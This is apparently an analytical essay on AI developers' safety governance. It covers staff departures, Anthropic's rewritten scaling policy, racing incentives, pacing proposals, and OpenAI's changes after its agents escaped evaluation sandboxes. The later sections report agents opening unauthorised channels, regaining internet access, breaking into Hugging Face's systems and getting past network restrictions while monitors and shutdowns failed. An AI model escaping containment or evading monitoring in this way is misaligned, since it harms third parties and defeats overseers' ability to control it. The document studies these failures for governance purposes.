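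Senior staff have left or changed roles throughout this period. Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, estimated in August of that year that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers on long-term AI safety had gone. When OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024, its members included five of the company's technical leaders. By the end of the year, two of them, John Schulman and Lilian Weng, had left OpenAI, and a third, Madry, had changed jobs. In July 2026 the head of safety systems announced his departure, days before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain.

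### Lost authority or ordinary reorganisation?

These changes could mean that safety staff have lost authority, or they could be what happens at any company that grows quickly, reorganises often and employs people whom competitors want to hire. Either explanation would account for dissolved teams and departures, so counting them doesn't show which is right.

Computing power is a better test, because researchers can't do much without it. If a company dissolves a team but the team's work keeps the same resources elsewhere, the change is probably administrative. Superalignment, the strongest case of lost authority in OpenAI's record, fails this test if Fortune's sources were right, because the team had trouble getting resources even before it closed. Leike's public complaint supports the same explanation, and he had little to gain from making it.

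The closure of Mission Alignment looks most like ordinary reorganisation. The team was small, and there is no sign that it had any say over releases, so closing it is unlikely to have weakened anyone's power to stop one. AGI Readiness is an intermediate case. It had no formal veto either, but its staff could tell senior leaders that the company was unprepared, and the people who inherited its research may not have the same access to those leaders.

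Preparedness is the hardest to judge. Specialist leaders under one head of safety could work well, and the arrangement might even help them work more closely with the staff building the models. But a model that can hack well and also work alone for days is more dangerous than either ability alone would make it, and nobody may be responsible for assessing the two together. OpenAI has not said publicly whether one person still prepares the overall assessment for the Safety Advisory Group, or whether that person can reach the SSC without management's permission.

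When safety researchers change companies, the move is weaker evidence against their old employer than it looks. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, but engineers in general were moving the same way. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was about eleven to one. Some safety researchers would therefore have gone to Anthropic anyway. People also move the other way, as Scandinaro did, and Schulman left Anthropic after about six months.

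Safety teams have also changed at OpenAI's competitors. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new products against the company's AI principles, around the start of 2024. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions.

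xAI may be in a worse position than any of them. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" there, and the company has published much less about its procedures than OpenAI. At the trial OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported. Musk himself agreed under oath that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk and that xAI has this problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

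Reorganisation is common in the industry, so a dissolved team at OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean the company is less concerned about safety. But OpenAI's most prominent safety teams have closed or changed leaders unusually often. This turnover causes problems even when nobody intends to weaken safety, because new staff have to learn which warnings earlier teams raised and what management did about them.

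Three kinds of internal data would settle much of the argument: the share of computing power that safety work received each year, the number of safety recommendations that management rejected, and how often OpenAI dissolved comparable product teams. A falling share and more rejections would indicate lost authority. If product teams closed as often as safety teams and safety work kept its resources, ordinary reorganisation would be the better explanation. The company could publish all three without revealing how its models work.

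### How the power to stop a release could grow or shrink

Developers could strengthen their safety reviews with little extra work by making it easier to see when someone overrules the reviewers. OpenAI already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It could also require the chief executive to explain any rejection of the group's recommendations in writing and send the explanation to the Safety and Security Committee before launch. The chief executive would still decide, but the committee would learn of any disagreement in time to act. Google DeepMind could start by naming the people who accept the remaining risk.

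Anthropic says it may later require outside reviews of a Risk Report to be finished before the board and the Trust consider it, and that it will try to do this in the meantime. Outside reviewers now receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. When both the board and the Trust must approve a report, finishing the reviews first would give them an independent opinion before they decide.

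A more ambitious proposal is an internal audit function, a team inside the company that checks whether its controls work and reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would identify the greatest risks and propose a plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors would then collect evidence and report their findings.

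The auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as monitoring and protection against theft), or the company's decision-making. Checking models gives the most direct information about danger, but it needs scarce experts and can delay releases, and its results quickly go out of date. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of decision-making as the cheapest and longest-lasting of the three. Such audits would cover release approvals, how staff take concerns to the board, and the power to override a safety control.

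An audit of decision-making would also address the problems in OpenAI's record. For each launch in the past year, auditors could compare the date of the safety review with the date customers got access, check what the board knew by then, and note every recommendation that management rejected. They would probably have found the Bing test in India without relying on a newspaper report or a lawsuit. Anthropic already does something close to this. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether it has followed its safety policy. That review covers only procedure, so it could not show that a model approved through the correct steps was dangerous.

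Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases after they had happened. More frequent audits would help, but they would interrupt safety and development staff more often. An outside firm would be more independent than an in-house team, whose members depend on the company for their careers, but showing it sensitive material increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head who can bring in outside specialists.

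An auditor cannot stop a release, and is only as independent as the board that receives the report. At OpenAI, auditors who reported to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would strengthen a committee with no known staff, but auditors who reported only to the company's board would add much less. At SpaceX, auditors would report to directors whom Musk can replace. Audits would therefore help most where the board is already fairly independent but lacks information.

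The power to stop a release could also shrink without any change to the written rules. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which the company's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool makes it easier to stop workloads, but it adds little independent control if only the managers running the work may use it.

Small updates could have a similar effect. If a developer released five updates, each 10% better than the last on some dangerous task, none might seem to need a full review, although the final model would be about 61% better than the original model (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Google DeepMind guards against this by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed. OpenAI's framework sets no such baseline for incremental updates, so the Safety Advisory Group would have to notice the accumulated change itself.

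## How competition changes safety commitments, and proposals for joint limits

A safety framework binds only the developer that wrote it, and that developer can usually rewrite it. If competitors lack similar safeguards, a developer that keeps its promises may lose customers, staff and influence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the best record of this pressure, since Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes across its nine versions. The policy was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI.

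### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not put the next level's safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

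According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have loosened its rules only in consultation with governments, and would have explained its reasons publicly as far as possible.

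The exception grew in October 2024 with version 2.0. From then on, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In return, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. This exception was also in a footnote, and the main text of the May 2025 version still required Anthropic to pause training until its security was good enough and, in the worst case, to delete a model it could not protect.

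Anthropic also weakened other commitments as the time to meet them approached. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for each new safety level before it trained models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying it was an unnecessary complication. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people with regular access to the systems that process its models. Later that month it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't warrant defending against such insiders, and this may be right. But when a company relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is correcting the standard or would otherwise have missed it.

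### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which then meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, the company would have had to argue in detail that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy that set the threshold with version 3.0, which has no such threshold.

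| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Fixed safety levels, each with its own standards | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
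| Security against theft by powerful states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry, plus research by Anthropic |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on the overall danger, every three to six months |
| Outside review | An annual check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus reviews of some Risk Reports |
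| Safety goals | No public list | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals |

GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The commitments it gave up all concern stronger safeguards it would have needed later.

The additions mostly make Anthropic more open. In a Risk Report, the company must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If a model poses a significant risk, the company must acknowledge this in the report, even when Anthropic adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They publish their view of the company's reasoning and of whether its redactions hide anything important.

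The roadmap is less binding, as Anthropic describes its goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an in-house method that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is a good sign, but Anthropic set the goal and the deadline and judged the result itself.

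### The clauses about competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, those that reach the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
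- **All competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Three developers could be level, with Anthropic and one other being careful and the third careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would then apply, because it would have no clear lead and one of its competitors would be unsafe. Yet a race would be most dangerous in this situation, which probably describes the industry in late 2026 better than the first two on the list.

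Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The company presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition shows that Anthropic has not ruled out pausing alone, but nobody could easily prove that it had failed to consider a pause.

The later revisions changed less. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, made two changes that matter more here. The full Risk Report now goes to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Anthropic also specified that the research threshold depends on the overall pace of progress. If human-led progress fell by half and AI tools doubled it back to its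 old speed, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI would be doing much of the work.

Anthropic told investors in November 2026, within nine months of the rewrite, that it had met this threshold. Under the 2025 policy, a doubling of the pace of progress would have required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop powerful states from stealing the model, and to hold back if it didn't. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to carry out its own safety plans and to get an outside review if it withholds important information from the Risk Report.

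### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic's main argument against unilateral commitments is that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

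Anthropic also rewrote its policy because the old one discouraged candour. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so the people assessing the model had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the most demanding security standards were not currently achievable.

Both reasons have some merit, but Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It already had an exception for that situation, and could have waited until the exception was needed and then used it openly. Anthropic would then have had to say publicly that AI had become dangerous and that it was lowering its standards anyway. By changing the policy in advance, the company avoided having to make that announcement, although a Risk Report might still contain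 something similar.

GovAI's researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more openness in return, which they think was the best option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

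GovAI still has serious objections. A real pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, and a frank Risk Report will not attract the same attention. Other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. Anthropic also let people believe its promise was firmer than it was, so they have less reason to trust its next one. GovAI would have liked more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

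I find no good answer to that last suggestion in Anthropic's reasoning. Board approval would take days rather than years, and no competitor could exploit the delay much.

Some critics think the whole strategy is wrong. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. Better reporting of the risks would hardly satisfy such critics.

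### What other developers promise

Anthropic's competitors had allowed for each other's behaviour well before 2026.

| Framework | What a competitor's weaker safeguards change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the danger and seeks regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead |
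| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of its own safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | A Meta model may count as less dangerous, because attackers already have an alternative |

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set four risk levels in each of four fields, including persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The April 2025 version cut the levels to two, dropped persuasion and added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall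 risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were at the time, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, is narrower. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework a year earlier, so regulators can apparently keep a developer working on a risk that it has stopped covering voluntarily.

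Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about a year earlier. Its February 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little good unless other developers adopted them too, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Google DeepMind's 2026 update still raised its security standard, so competition has not weakened every later version of these commitments.

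The most serious category in Meta's 2025 framework covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would fall outside that category, and Meta wouldn't have to invoke an exception or announce anything. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its 2023 footnote, warning that it could lead to a "race to the bottom".

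### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why a developer might continue at full speed even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back while they make a model safer or to continue at full speed. Each cell gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

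If B holds back, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by holding back. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that continues. Continuing is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 if the other developer holds back and 1 − 2 = −1 if it doesn't. Holding back is still worth 3 and 0 respectively, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Two developers that understand this will both hold back, and the regulator will never have to impose the penalty.

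But the regulator may not catch every violation. If it catches one with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*. Continuing always gives a developer 1 more than holding back (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the penalty works only if 2*p* > 1, meaning the chance of detection is greater than one half. If the chance were only a quarter, the penalty would have to exceed 4, the value of the best possible outcome. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker detection to some extent, and vice versa. But detection is likely to be the harder part, because a company can use a model for its own research without any customer noticing.

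The game is played only once, and repeating it could make cooperation easier. Suppose each developer holds back until the other continues, and then continues in every later round. The first developer to continue gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperation can then survive without a regulator if the developers value each round at least a third as much as the one before. Each developer would still have to see what the other was doing, and one that expected the next model to decide the race permanently would care little about later rounds.

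One could also dispute the numbers. If a race were so dangerous that both developers got −1 instead of 1, a developer facing a fast competitor would do better to hold back and get 0. Someone who believes this has a reason to hold back alone, and may regard Anthropic's 2023 promise as sensible rather than naive. The table also omits the public, which bears much of the risk, and treats each company as a single person, although staff, founders and investors may want different things. With more than two developers, one beyond the regulator's reach, perhaps in another country, could undermine the bargain for the rest.

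Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is an offer to cooperate, but it takes effect only when there is strong evidence about all of them. Two developers with the same clause could both continue while each waits for evidence about the other. Public Risk Reports would help by providing some of that evidence. OpenAI's competitor clause protects against developers lowering each other's safety standards. Two developers that must each remain safer than the other cannot pull each other down in this way, but a third developer without such a rule can still cause both to lower their standards.

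### The proposals of 2026

In the game, both developers would welcome a penalty that applied to them both. Real developers cannot easily create one by contract, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. It is uncertain how far a safety agreement would be exempt. This is one reason most of the 2026 proposals involve governments.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Their request addresses how to detect violations of a limit, and penalties would do little without detection.

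Amodei had already asked for compulsory limits in June, when he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His plan had three steps: developers would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

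Amodei's second essay, in November, turned this into an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators must work inside developers with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit must prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement.
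5. Government must be able to control the pace of the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters for a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Embedded evaluators would be important for enforcing the limit because they could see how staff were using a model inside the company.

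Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because the case for slowing down rather than stopping depends on that view.

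OpenAI published its own proposal for common standards on 22 September, and Altman presented the ideas to the United Nations Security Council the next day. He asked for shared methods of testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping people in control, so that countries could compare evidence and check whether developers complied (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also wanted incidents reported quickly, and argued that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

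That last condition could be much stricter than Amodei's speed limit. A developer can satisfy a speed limit by waiting, but one that could not make the case for control would have to stop until it could. How strict the condition was in practice would depend on who judged the case. If developers judged their own, the standard might have little effect. A common threshold with an independent judge would come close to the fifth of Amodei's principles.

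### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established companies. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Amodei writes that his company has faced this accusation before.

Some parts of the plan could favour the leading developers. Audits and embedded evaluators have costs that don't shrink much with the size of the company. An extra $20 million a year would hardly matter to a developer with billions in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up with $50 million. A ban on training beyond a certain level would also favour whoever was ahead when it began.

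The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. It would mainly delay a developer that had just built a much stronger model, giving its competitors time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this rule.

Both companies claim to have considered smaller competitors. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in the established companies. They would presumably say this whether or not it was true. Exemptions in an actual bill, such as a computing power threshold below which the rules did not apply, would be better evidence.

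The rules could be good even if the motive for them were selfish. Both developers in the game gain from a penalty on continuing, and the public might too. The stronger form of the objection is that companies that help define the tests can choose ones they already pass.

### Which promises have cost something

A developer gives up almost nothing by calling for a slowdown, so giving up time or money is better evidence of what it will do. As of early December 2026, few examples of this are on record, and most come from Anthropic.

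Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. The training pause connected with the Hugging Face incident gives some support to the first claim, but a company has many reasons to stop after its models have broken into another company's systems. Altman gave no date or condition for slowing down again, so nobody can check whether he has kept that promise.

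Anthropic's promises are easier to check, though some burden the company much more than others. Since the September essay, it has begun working with embedded evaluators. This takes staff time and exposes the company to criticism, but it need not delay a model. Anthropic has also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

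Anthropic's two-week wait is between 16% and 23% as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to a decisive level of capability once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days in total. The actual delay may be even shorter if Anthropic would have spent much of that time testing the model anyway. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", which seems accurate.

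The delay to its next model is more substantial. Parekh reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (also covered in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This could set back every later model by six weeks. Together with the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported, the delay is the most expensive voluntary restraint that any frontier developer has announced in 2026. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the training would otherwise have begun in November, and Anthropic can use the freed computing power to serve customers or do other research. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a large loss.

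None of these measures is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic cannot change without the board's approval. Amodei, the chief executive, could probably withdraw a promise made in his essay without that approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date, around the time the training delay should end. If competitors have announced comparable delays by then, that will be the first good evidence that one developer's restraint can spread to others. If they have not, and Anthropic returns to full speed for that reason, it will be acting as version 3.0 led people to expect.

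## What OpenAI changed after its models broke into Hugging Face

Most of OpenAI's safety rules cover model releases, but its most serious known accident happened before any release. In July 2026, models under evaluation left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never meant to sell caused most of the damage. The accident therefore tested how OpenAI decides to stop internal work.

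### Who knew, and who decided

The first signs came in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) communicate through an unauthorised channel and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and noticed the unauthorised channel. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, according to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

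A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, closed the gaps it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders running the response did not know about the channel, although two groups of employees had already seen it. Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

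Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert on 19 July, it began to investigate its agents. On 20 July it linked them to the breach, informed Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

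In this account, on-call staff and the leaders of the incident response made the decisions. It shows no involvement by the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before the discovery. OpenAI writes that its established safety governance covered the investigation and the repairs. It describes the general duties of the group and the committee, but not what either decided.

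OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC heard about the warnings in May and June. If it did and let the evaluations continue, its members' judgement is in doubt. It seems more likely that nobody told them, since even the leaders of the response lacked the key facts. In that case, the committee's power to halt work was useless because the members did not know they had a reason to use it.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of some models and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

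OpenAI's misjudgment of one model is only part of the explanation, because the company had also left a whole category of risky work unmonitored. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the system used for evaluations had no monitoring by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that paying close attention to agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

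### Two pauses and a new model

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer.

Meanwhile, tests of OpenAI's next model, Astra, gave the company a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

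Astra had no part in the break-in, so this slowdown followed from a test result and an existing rule. That makes it better evidence than the pause after the accident that the Preparedness Framework affects decisions. But the timing also contributed to the slowdown, because carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. OpenAI had admitted its role at Hugging Face only 17 days earlier, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in three weeks.

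OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. The share of OpenAI's total computing power is smaller. If the monitored work took up 30% of the total, for example, monitoring would take up another 6% (0.2 × 30), which is still a lot for a company that is short of computing power.

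OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had first raised the possibility of a Critical designation 25 days earlier. By the autumn, customers were using the model under the name GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

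One test that OpenAI cites in Astra's favour tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood.

On 20 September, another internal research model got around the network restrictions during training. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had told House Democrats about its work on automated shutdown, according to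 Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

OpenAI considered this escape less serious than the earlier ones, according to 新京报's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). It still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to start a new training run for the model involved. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient.

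### Better safeguards, but who has more power?

The changes fall into three groups. Some are technical safeguards, some are procedures, and a few affect who gets to decide.

| Announced | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Stricter isolation, access controls and monitoring for Astra | Technical safeguards |
| 18 August | Two-week training pause, with the largest run on hold | Nothing permanent; management used a power it already had |
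| 18 August | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Technical safeguard |
| 18 August | Staff must pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Procedure, and the responders' power to decide |
| 26 August | Plan to specify who can stop a run and who can approve its restart | Power to decide, but OpenAI has not published the names or roles |
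| 1 September | Astra designated as Critical | Nothing new; OpenAI applied an existing threshold |
| 16 September | New process for reporting safety problems internally | Procedure |
| 28 September | Guidelines for written safety evidence before a large training run continues | Procedure, still in development |
| 9 November | Control Room, a central system for stopping research workloads | Technical safeguard |
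| 18 November | Automatic stop if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet | Technical safeguard, and staff no longer have to decide |

The 30-minute rule may matter most for its effect on the authority to stop an evaluation. In June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they are supposed to stop unless they can show that the alert is false. The September run still lasted about five times as long as the rule allows, perhaps because the alert was not in the most severe category or because the responders relied on an automatic shutdown that did not work.

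Control Room addresses the second possibility. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself breaks down. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, so a faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff decided not to. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an automatic stop, which would help more in such a case because it doesn't depend on a person's judgement.

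Better reporting inside the company could help too. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the reporting process that OpenAI introduced when it disclosed those incidents. OpenAI had been slow to tell at least one victim. TechSpot reports that an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September.

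None of these changes gave more power to anyone independent of management. The SSC gained a qualified member when Paul Christiano joined in September, but its authority is the same as it was in October 2025. OpenAI has not announced that the committee must approve restarting a run after a serious incident. The disputed July changes to the Preparedness team make it even harder to tell who would bring such a question to the committee.

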